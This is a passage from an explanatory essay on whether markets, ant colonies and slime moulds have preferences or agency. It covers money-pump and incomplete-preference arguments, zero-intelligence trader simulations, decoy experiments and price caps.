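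This is strong evidence against Gorman's kind of representative, because the method doesn't assume any particular form for the utility functions. The test is also lenient, since it uses only five quarters of data for each household. But the result doesn't show that the households' total purchases were inconsistent. Jerison notes that total demand, followed over time, rarely violates the requirements for a single consumer. This may partly be because societies tend to get richer. If people can afford more every year, last year's budget wouldn't have covered this year's basket, so there are few chances to observe a reversal like Ann and Ben's.

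### When a policy changes the representative

The positive representative might therefore still be useful for forecasting, which is all that Friedman's "as if" argument requires. Kirman replies that even its forecasts may fail when a policy affects some people more than others. Suppose the town's government moves 50 from the bread people to the milk people. The representative used to spend half its income on bread and now spends a quarter. A forecast based on the old representative would have shown no change.

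Kirman gives two examples from economists who noticed the problem in their own models. Kupiec and Sharpe studied rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These rules bind only some investors, so changing them changes the representative investor, and using the old one gives misleading results. Geweke found a similar error in estimates of the effects of producer subsidies.

A failed forecast can also be hard to interpret, because a test of a representative consumer always tests both a theory of behaviour and the assumption that one consumer can represent the whole market. For example, total consumption in the United States responds less to changes in income than a standard theory of saving predicts for one person. Economists tried to make the theory fit by giving the representative consumer increasingly elaborate foresight. Clarida instead modelled people of different ages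 who all follow the standard theory, and their total consumption was about as smooth as the real total.

Someone who regards the market's objective as a modelling device can accept all of this, and learns from it only where the device stops working. For a defender of real patterns, the representative consumer is real wherever it predicts total purchases accurately and concisely. That seems right for the town as long as incomes stay fixed. But the pattern is in what the town buys, and it would be a mistake to infer from it what would be good for the people there.

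On the causal view, whether the market has a preference depends on what we change. If we change prices, the town responds exactly as a consumer with the representative's utility function would. If we change who has the money, the utility function changes even though nobody's tastes do. We could repair the model by including the distribution of income, as Sandomirskiy and Ushchev do. The market's supposed preference between bread and milk would then depend on which people are rich. This is easier to explain if the preference is a summary of many people's purchases than if it belongs to the market itself.

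Those who think a preference needs a unified agent can accept Samuelson's case, because somebody in it compares the possible outcomes and distributes income accordingly. The preference belongs to that planner, just as the preference for a shorter total travel time belonged to the city council and not to the traffic. Families may be a better candidate for a group with its own preference, since their members can discuss what to buy and share the cost. The Spanish households were all couples, and about 95% of them passed the test for a single consistent consumer. But five quarters of shopping is too short a record to prove much about a family, and a couple in which one person made all the decisions would also have passed.

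## Whether a market that cannot be exploited must have a utility function

Financial markets are hard to exploit because when somebody finds a way to make a sure profit, competitors usually copy it until the profit is gone. According to a popular argument, anything that nobody can exploit must behave as if it had a utility function. If the argument is right, a market should have one even though its total purchases needn't match those of any single consumer.

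### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job offer in 1955. You hold a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the slightly higher salary doesn't make up for the lost prestige. For the same reason, you prefer the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But you prefer the assistant post to the full professorship, because an extra $1,000 is enough to make up for the lost prestige. The dean charges you $20 for each of three swaps, from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. These swaps are a *money pump* because they leave you with the contract you started with and $60 less.

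You could avoid this pump if you knew all the offers in advance. You would see that accepting the second swap leads to the third, and stop at the assistant post. So Gustafsson changes the order. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving you with the full professorship. If you refuse, he offers the associate post for free, and if you refuse that, the assistant post. Now foresight doesn't help:

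1. At the last offer, you would swap the full professorship for the assistant post.
2. The second offer is therefore really a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and you would take the associate post.
3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. You pay the $20 for a contract that you already had.

Pumps like this give us reason to expect that anything hard to exploit has preferences without cycles. But that isn't enough for a utility function, because the preferences may be *incomplete*. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album, but they may still have no preference. A utility function can't describe such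 a *preferential gap*, because it would have to give the egg the same utility as the album both with and without the dollar, yet the person prefers having the dollar.

Exploitation plays no part in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best known of the theorems that people often cite as proof that anything without a utility function can be exploited. The theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent preferences over gambles. One condition is completeness, which means that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley concludes that anyone who thinks incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable needs a separate argument, with assumptions that we can dispute.

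### The pepper and mushroom market

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that markets have gaps in their preferences. He thought that nobody can exploit a market through a cycle of trades, but that a market has no utility function because its choices depend on who holds the wealth.

Suppose that a market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice always spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Measure wealth in peppers, and write m for the price of a mushroom and a for Alice's share of the wealth. Total wealth is then 100 + 100·m. Alice and Bob together spend a fraction 2a/3 + (1 − a)/3 = (1 + a)/3 of it on peppers. This has to equal the value of all the peppers, so

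(1 + a)/3 × (100 + 100·m) = 100, which gives m = (2 − a)/(1 + a).

| | Alice owns 80% | Alice owns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice holds | 88.9 peppers, 66.7 mushrooms | 33.3 peppers, 11.1 mushrooms |
| Bob holds | 11.1 peppers, 33.3 mushrooms | 66.7 peppers, 88.9 mushrooms |
| Price of a mushroom | 2/3 of a pepper | 3/2 peppers |
| An outsider offers one mushroom for one pepper | The market refuses | The market accepts |
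| An outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom | The market accepts | The market refuses |

The two columns have the same totals but opposite answers. The market could move from one column to the other without gaining or losing any mushrooms. For example, Alice might lose a bet with Bob about the weather. An outsider who knew only the totals would then think that the market's preferences had changed.

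Wentworth treats the market as a committee in which every trader has a veto, so it accepts a trade only if nobody ends up worse off. To money-pump this committee, an outsider would have to return everyone to their original holdings with, say, one pepper missing. That would leave somebody worse off, which can't happen if none of the accepted trades does. The committee's preferences also have a gap between the two columns, because Alice would veto a move from the first to the second and Bob would veto the reverse.

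Real traders have less power than the members of a veto committee. Alice can sell mushrooms to a stranger without asking Bob, even if the sale lowers the price of his. Wentworth argues that any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options, with or without gaps, matches those of some veto committee. So behaving like such a committee is weak evidence that a person has separate members inside.

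### Sure losses and missed gains

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Wentworth in a conversation he later published in stylised form. He said the market could have preferences over who holds what, rather than over total peppers and mushrooms. The two columns of the table would then be different outcomes, and the market could respond differently in each without being inconsistent.

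Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up gains. Suppose that it receives two offers:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 3 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 1 mushroom.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob 2 more mushrooms. An outsider can't force a loss on this market, but the market misses a gain for both of them. Avoiding money pumps is thus a weaker requirement than taking every sure gain, and Wentworth thought that competition forces real systems only to avoid the pumps.

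Soares replied that capable traders would find a way to take the gain. When a mushroom trades for 2/3 of a pepper, the 3 mushrooms in the first offer are worth 2 peppers. Bob could give Alice two of the mushrooms for her lost pepper and keep the third, and both would be better off. Soares thought very capable traders could take the gain even without side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, or the other way round. Both stand to gain if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes.

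Utilities have no common scale, so we can't work out from Alice's and Bob's utility functions how they should divide a gain. Soares agreed that we would also need to know something else, such as what each of them considers fair. Wentworth kept a more modest claim about existing systems, that the organs of a body don't negotiate side payments in energy and traders in today's markets often coordinate badly. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

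Part of Wentworth's original point also holds with side payments. Even if Alice and Bob can pay each other, the market in the first column will refuse a mushroom for a pepper, while the market in the second column will still accept. The first market refuses because the trade loses value at that price, so no payment could make both of them better off. To give the market one ranking of its totals, Alice and Bob would have to agree in advance how much each person's gains count.

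### A contract about pizza

Wentworth later came to agree with Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of a veto committee have a reason to sign contracts that remove the important gaps. In their example, David and John share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David's utility is 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's is 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni.

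John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to swap their mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree to give up both vetoes. Whether this benefits both of them depends on how often each offer comes, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide who gives up his veto.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on 20 evenings out of 100 John and David have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both always give way, David loses overall. So they sign a contract under which John always gives way, and a single random draw gives a 1/4 chance that David does too.

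| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| Only John gives way | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| Contract with the draw, on average | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

On average, the contract replaces 20 evenings of mushroom with 20 of pepperoni and leaves the number of anchovy evenings unchanged, so both expect to gain.

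Wentworth and Lorell's general argument concerns any three options, A, B and C, where the group prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of the other two. No utility function can fit these preferences, since C would need the same utility as both A and B. For any such trio, a contract with suitable probabilities can shift some of the chance of A to B. The group can keep improving its contract until no such trio is left. We can then fit a utility function by giving the same utility to options with a gap between them. For instance, if David keeps his veto after the draw, anchovy and pepperoni have the same utility, which is higher than mushroom's.

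If David has to give way in the draw, he gets 220, less than the 260 he would have had without a contract. If he doesn't, John gets 100 instead of 120. Whichever result comes up, one of them would have vetoed it, yet both want to sign. This breaks Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other.

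Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that for anyone with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, this principle conflicts with Independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, derive a similar conflict for judgements about which outcomes are better for a group. They replace Independence with the principle that a gamble is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They treat the conflict as an argument against gaps, but think that people who believe in gaps would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. David and John also have to give it up if they sign the contract, and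 they need some way to enforce it, because whoever loses the draw will want his veto back.

### What a contract would do to the market

We can apply the same idea to the peppers and mushrooms. Suppose that Alice's utility is ⅔·log(peppers) + ⅓·log(mushrooms), which gives her the spending habits described above, and that Bob's is the same with the fractions swapped. Before any offers arrive, they agree to add up their utilities with a weight of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, and to accept whatever raises the sum. If the market holds P peppers and M mushrooms and they divide these in the best way, the sum is

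0.6·log P + 0.4·log M

plus a constant. The market now has a utility function over its totals, and it values a mushroom at 2/3 of a pepper when P = M, as in the first column of the table. With the weights reversed, the function would be 0.4·log P + 0.6·log M and a mushroom would be worth 3/2 peppers. Either contract gives the market a complete ranking, so the requirement to avoid losses and take joint gains doesn't tell us which of these utility functions it will have. That depends on the bargain, and probably on who was richer when they made it.

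Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets behave like one agent why they aren't rich yet. If traders are leaving joint gains unclaimed, someone could arrange the missing contracts and charge a share of the benefit. But commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* point out ordinary reasons why nobody might do so. Contracts cost money to write, and people who keep their valuations private may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit them both, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved. A commenter also notes that some choices can't be reversed. If a rescue boat has room for only one of two people, neither is likely to sign away his place for a better deal later.

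Differences in belief are a more basic problem. Wentworth and Lorell accept that David and John may not find probabilities that suit them both if the two expect different offers, and suggest that bets or insurance might then help. But a bet about the weather moved the pepper and mushroom market from one column to the other. Traders who disagree about the future may want contracts that shift wealth to whoever turns out to be right. They could then capture every gain they see while their market still has no fixed utility function.

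### Planning ahead with gaps

Thornley objects that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule that refuses any swap some member currently dislikes. If a single agent with the same preference gaps as David and John knew that pepperoni would be offered after anchovy, it could accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni later. It has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so it would never act against its preferences, and it would need no contract.

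Thornley proposes that the agent also avoid losses by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. He proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to catch agents with gaps. Suppose that someone already owns the egg, has a gap between it and the album, and wouldn't have the gap closed by a few dollars either way. They get four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

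1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Anyone who refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. At the last offer, the owner might choose either way. A cautious owner would therefore take the free album at the third offer rather than risk paying for it. At the second offer, the owner is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again might choose either. So paying $1 at the first offer seems safest, and the owner has paid for an egg they could have kept for free.

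Thornley's policy blocks this pump. An owner who has refused the free album won't then pay $1 for it, and one who has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't pay $2, so they can safely refuse everything. Gustafsson replies that the owner has no reason to follow the policy when the last offer comes, because the free album is gone by then and he thinks a rational choice should depend only on the options that remain. This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires. But Thornley wants to know whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences, and for that purpose it matters more that an agent can follow the policy without ending up worse off by its own standards.

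Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a gamble, with some probability of getting pepperoni later. If the agent doesn't know that pepperoni is possible, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might do well to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this depends on which offers are likely. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing something better than A, and in the other, choosing B means missing something better than B. The chance of a missed gain is then one half whichever option the designer makes the agent choose.

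Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's idea into a general rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that wasn't worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even when it is uncertain about the future. This refutes the claim that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid both.

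Wentworth replied that the rule may make little practical difference, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way. Petersen also proves that for agents that discover new choices as they go, there are always some options left between which the choice is arbitrary. Both points seem right. Knowing the mule's plan is enough to predict what it will do, but would mislead someone who wants to know what it prefers.

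Thornley's solution is harder for a market to use than for a single agent. Once David and John have anchovy, David has the pizza he likes best of the three and will want to veto the pepperoni. If John foresees this, he will veto the anchovy. So they still need a contract that binds David, though it could cover only this sequence of offers and leave their other gaps unchanged. Alice and Bob could likewise agree to share the gains from outsiders' offers without agreeing on whether Alice should own 80% of the wealth or 20%. They would miss some of the gains from sharing risks, but nobody could pump them, and their market would still have no preference between the two columns.

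## What experiments on traders, ants and slime moulds show

When a collective behaves as if it had a preference, the behaviour might be explained by what its parts want, by the rules under which they interact, or by selection that removed whatever did badly. A real market has all three, since traders want things, follow rules and go bankrupt. Experimenters can remove one and see whether the as-if behaviour persists.

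### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated a double auction among traders with no aims. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post offers, and a trade happens when a bid and an offer meet. The traders were "zero-intelligence" programs that named prices at random. Some had to obey a budget rule, under which buyers could not bid more than the item was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than their cost.

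Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders capture. The budget rule was enough to bring it close to 100%, about what human traders achieve in the laboratory.

We can see the effect of the budget rule in a small market with invented numbers. One buyer values an item at 10 and another at 4. One seller has a cost of 2 and another 8. The largest possible total gain is 8, which requires the first buyer to trade with the first seller and nobody else to trade. Under the budget rule, buyers bid any amount from 0 up to their value, and sellers ask for any amount from their cost up to 12. Buyers and sellers keep meeting in random pairs, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

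| Pair | Chance of a trade each time they meet | Chance that they trade first | Total gains in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10, cost 2 | 32% | 76% | 8 |
| Value 10, cost 8 | 5% | 12% | 4 |
| Value 4, cost 2 | 5% | 12% | 4 |
| Value 4, cost 8 | 0% | 0% | – |

The average gain is about 7.05, or 88% of the maximum. Without the rule, everybody names prices between 0 and 12, so both buyers and both sellers eventually trade. The total gain is then (10 + 4) − (2 + 8) = 4, or 50% of the maximum, no matter who trades with whom.

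No program in this market tries to gain anything. The rule works because the pair with the most to gain also has the widest range of prices both can accept, so their random bids and offers are the most likely to match. Gode and Sunder concluded that the invisible hand can produce aggregate rationality even from irrational individuals.

But the traders' aims haven't disappeared completely. If we swapped the sellers' costs, the best trade would involve the other seller, and the random traders would usually find that trade instead. The programs don't pursue their own gain, but somebody has set limits on what each will accept, based on a valuation. Total gains are a sum of these valuations, so the quantity that the market nearly maximises still depends on them.

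Critics make a related objection to the budget rule, which Gode and Sunder treated as a discipline that the market imposes. An auctioneer doesn't usually know what an item is worth to a bidder, so he can't stop her from paying more than that. In most real markets the bidder has to stop herself, because she doesn't want to lose money. Critics also dispute that prices in the simulations converge to the equilibrium price.

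*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 results and found that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. This fits the idea that structure matters, but the efficiency depends on a particular version of the double auction. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, also draws a more limited conclusion from simulations of this kind, that some important market outcomes, but not all, are robust to how intelligent the traders are.

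### Random shoppers and lucky travellers

The economist Gary Becker had already argued in 1962 that budgets can explain some of the behaviour usually credited to rational choice. Suppose many shoppers each have 12 to spend on bread and milk, and each spends a random share on bread, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely. On average they spend 6 on bread, so they buy an average of 6 loaves when bread costs 1 and 3 when it costs 2.

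Demand falls as the price rises, as it does in textbook theory, although none of these shoppers cares about prices or even about bread. A higher price makes baskets with a lot of bread unaffordable. If the crowd is large, its total purchases are almost exactly those of a representative consumer who always spends half their income on each good. As in Grandmont's example, the shoppers produce orderly total demand without maximising anything.

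Armen Alchian, another economist, used selection instead of budgets in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict which road the travellers still driving will be on later, because everyone else will have run out of petrol. Friedman's account of why firms seem to maximise profit relies on much the same idea. But selection can keep only what somebody has already tried, and Alchian stressed that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one.

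If the petrol stations moved to another road overnight, travellers who had chosen their road for its petrol would turn round. Those who had picked it by chance would keep going until they ran out, and a crowd would form on the new road only after another group had set out. So when conditions change, we can sometimes tell selection from choice by whether the same individuals adjust or different ones replace them.

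### How an ant colony picks a nest

Experimenters can compare an ant colony with a lone ant from the same species, though they can't give ants random preferences. The usual test adds a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the two existing options but not clearly worse than the other. If the chooser is consistent, adding an option should never make an existing one more popular (economists call this regularity) or change the ratio in which the existing ones are chosen.

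In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) ran this test on acorn ants. When their nest is destroyed, scouts look for a new one and the colony moves there together. Acorn ants like dark nests with small entrances. Nest A was dark but had a large entrance, and nest B had a small entrance but was bright. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split about equally between the two. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter, which might have been expected to make B look better, but the decoys had no effect.

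If each colony chose once, an even split among 26 colonies has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points in either direction, so the failure to find an effect doesn't rule out a modest one.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave a similar choice to both lone ants and whole colonies. The decoy swayed the lone ants towards the nest that was better than the decoy, but the colonies again ignored it. If this is right, a colony's consistency can't simply be the sum of its members' consistency.

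But the evidence about the lone ants is thin. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues (2026) point out that Sasaki and Pratt tested only 12 ants with one decoy and 14 with the other, and say they know of no other true decoy effect in insects. In their own experiment, 92 bumblebees fed from two artificial flower heads, one blue and one purple, each with ten cups of sugar water. For 61 of the bees, one head also had two yellow cups of plain water. After six feeding trips, the bees were no more likely to go first to the head that had carried the yellow cups.

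This study used different insects and decoys that offered no food, so it doesn't replicate the ant experiment. But Armand and colleagues also mention that an attempt to replicate 38 decoy experiments on people failed to reproduce most of the findings. If lone ants turned out to ignore decoys too, the colonies would still be consistent, but we would have less reason to attribute this to how a colony is organised.

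An ant colony can compare nests even if no individual ant compares them. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, note that a simple threshold model reproduces what colonies do. In the model, an ant that visits a nest accepts it and recruits others if the nest meets its threshold, and otherwise rejects it and keeps searching. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that workers of another ant species have different thresholds, and that their colonies prefer the better of two options.

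To see how this works, suppose that ten scouts visit each nest and that their thresholds run from 1 to 10:

1. A nest of quality 7 is good enough for seven of its ten visitors, who start recruiting.
2. A nest of quality 4 is good enough for four.
3. The better nest gains recruits faster, so the colony is likely to move there.
4. If we add a nest of quality 3, it gets three acceptances. It may take some scouts away from the other two nests, but a scout's verdict on one nest doesn't depend on the others, so their acceptances stay in the ratio 7 to 4.

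A scout ant that has seen only one of two nests can't prefer it to the other, yet the colony reliably picks the better one. The scouts do judge nests, though, and natural selection presumably shaped both the thresholds they use and the way they recruit other ants. Selection would then explain why the colony has this structure, which in turn explains the choice it makes today.

Colonies also avoid some other mistakes. It makes sense to decide quickly when two nests are nearly as good as each other, because choosing the worse one does little harm. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier findings that colonies choose faster when nests are similar, whereas lone ants choose more slowly. According to *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018), colonies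 are also less prone than lone ants to choose badly when there are many options. But *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that lone ants do better than colonies when the difference between two options is easy to perceive.

A colony's preferences can also change with experience. Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* describes an experiment in which colonies repeatedly moved house in conditions where only the entrance, or only the light level, distinguished a good nest from a bad one. Of the 26 colonies that learned to rely on entrances, 10 chose the nest with the small entrance before these moves and 17 did afterwards. Of the 28 that learned to rely on light, 16 chose the darker nest before and 19 afterwards, a change too small to mean much alone. Jørgensen and colleagues'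 result about independent mechanisms might rule out agency in a colony whose ants follow fixed rules. These colonies don't seem to work that way, although the totals don't show whether individual ants changed their standards or the colony changed how it used those standards.

### A slime mould and a third meal

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, gave slime moulds a version of the decoy test. They offered oats of three strengths, in the light or in the dark, so the slime moulds had to trade food against exposure to light. As Discover reported, an even split between two of the options became roughly 80% to 20% when a poor third option was added. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, this happened in starved slime moulds.

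A slime mould therefore fails a test that an ant colony passes. This is not what we would expect if consistent preferences came with unity of purpose, because a slime mould's nuclei all belong to one organism, while a colony consists of separate animals. Slime moulds can choose well in other tests. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, reports that they consistently pick the better of two options that differ in only one respect, and Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, found that they can compare options by sampling them repeatedly.

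Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) offer a structural explanation in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. In their model, commitment to an option attracts more commitment and also fades at a constant rate. When the feedback is strong, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even in favour of a worse option. The best feedback strength depends on the number of options, so a group well tuned for two may do badly with three. Depending on the settings, 96% of the group could end up at the best option, or only 36%, with 32% at each of two worse ones.

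Slime moulds have strong feedback, because tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and then carry more still. Acorn ants have weaker feedback in the early stages, when each recruiter leads one nestmate at a time to the new nest. Nicolis and colleagues think this may be why adding options changes the choices of slime moulds but not those of ants.

The model explains why preferences might shift, but it doesn't fully explain this shift. In the model, two equally attractive options should be chosen equally often over many trials, whatever third option we add. To explain the change from an even split to 80% and 20%, we need a reason why the poor option helps one of them more than the other. Perhaps the two weren't quite equal to begin with, or perhaps slime moulds compare options with one another, as Latty and Beekman suggest.

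*Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) describes slime moulds confined to dark shapes surrounded by blue light. Rhythmic contractions push fluid around the cell and shift its mass. ScienceAlert's *Physicists discover how slime mold makes decisions without a brain* reports that the slime moulds explored the shape and then escaped along its longest axis. The flow of fluid may be enough to explain this, though an observer could call it a preference for long axes.

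Inconsistent choices don't show that a system has no objective, either. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can violate both transitivity and the rule that a third option shouldn't affect the choice between two others. This can happen because the options on offer now may indicate what will be available soon. For example, if a poor but safe meal is in sight and will probably still be there later, it may be worth trying a risky one first. The animal's choice between two meals then depends on a third that it doesn't eat, although its objective has stayed the same. Acorn ants that ignore a decoy and slime moulds that don't could therefore both be choosing well by the standard of natural selection.

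### When a price cap leads to queues

Markets can't be put in a dish, but governments intervene in them all the time. The forum post that asked whether the invisible hand is an agent starts from what happens when a government caps a price. Shortages appear, people queue, quality falls and buyers offer side payments. The post's author calls this "pushback" and proposes four signs of agency that we could observe without assuming that markets think:

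- The system persists and adapts when its environment changes.
- Past interactions affect its later behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for.
- Different interventions cause different, structured responses, not just a general decline.
- After a disruption, the pattern recovers.

The author doesn't claim to know whether a market is an agent. These four signs include something like Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and traffic on the two roads seems to show them all. It adjusts to roadworks, yesterday's delays affect today's routes, a toll on one road has a different effect from tolls on both, and the old split returns when the roadworks end. Anyone who denies that traffic is an agent will need a stricter test than these signs.

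A commenter objected that a market isn't a separate thing, and that its behaviour is one way of adding up what many individuals do, which is somewhat predictable because people are similar. This may well be right about price caps, but how the individual responses combine also matters. The ant experiments show that it can produce a choice that no individual made.

The random traders show what pushback requires. If the government caps the price at 3 in the small market above, the seller whose cost is 8 drops out. Both buyers can afford the capped price, so each is equally likely to get the remaining item, and the average gain falls from 7.05 to 5. The programs don't make side payments because they have no way to do so.

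If the programs can also add a random side payment, the total a buyer pays can again be anything within her budget. The market then behaves exactly as it did before the cap, and the average gain returns to 7.05. The market has "pushed back" against the cap, although neither it nor any trader was trying to achieve anything. This required only a way round the cap and limits on what each trader would accept.

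Simulations of gentler price controls support the same conclusion. In theory, a ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in laboratory markets it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that simulated traders making random offers reproduce many, but not all, of the differences between the theory and the laboratory results. One reason is that a ceiling rules out the highest random offers, which lowers the average price. The remaining differences may depend on what human traders want or expect.

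The goal that the pushback is supposed to serve is also unclear. The post's author suggests that a relationship between scarcity and allocation survives when the price can't move, but a queue may give the goods to different people than a price would. Suppose petrol is capped at $1 a litre and two drivers each want 40 litres. A surgeon would pay up to $2 a litre and values an hour at $40. A student would pay up to $1.50 and values an hour at $5. At an uncapped price of $1.60, only the surgeon buys. Under the cap, the surgeon will queue for at most one hour and the student for up to four, so if the queue takes two hours, only the student buys. This reversal can be predicted from the two drivers' incentives, whereas the claim that "the market wants petrol to go to whoever will pay most" implies that the surgeon would still get it.

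To separate the two readings, we need a case where the market's supposed goal conflicts with the individuals' incentives. Suppose the government promises to abolish the cap if nobody queues for petrol for a week. The queues should disappear for that week if the market as a whole is trying to get rid of the cap, but they should stay if each driver is only responding to their own situation, just as the promised tax refund left the traffic on the two roads where it was. If the queues disappeared because a motorists' association organised a boycott, that would show that the association had a goal, not that the market did.

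Someone who thinks the market has a goal might say that it cares only about getting today's petrol to the people who would pay most, not about the cap. To test this, the government could distribute petrol by lottery and fine anyone who resells it more than they could gain from the sale. If drivers follow their own incentives, the petrol will stay with the winners. If it still reached the drivers who would pay most, even though everyone who resold it lost money by doing so, that would be evidence of a goal that the drivers' own interests don't explain.
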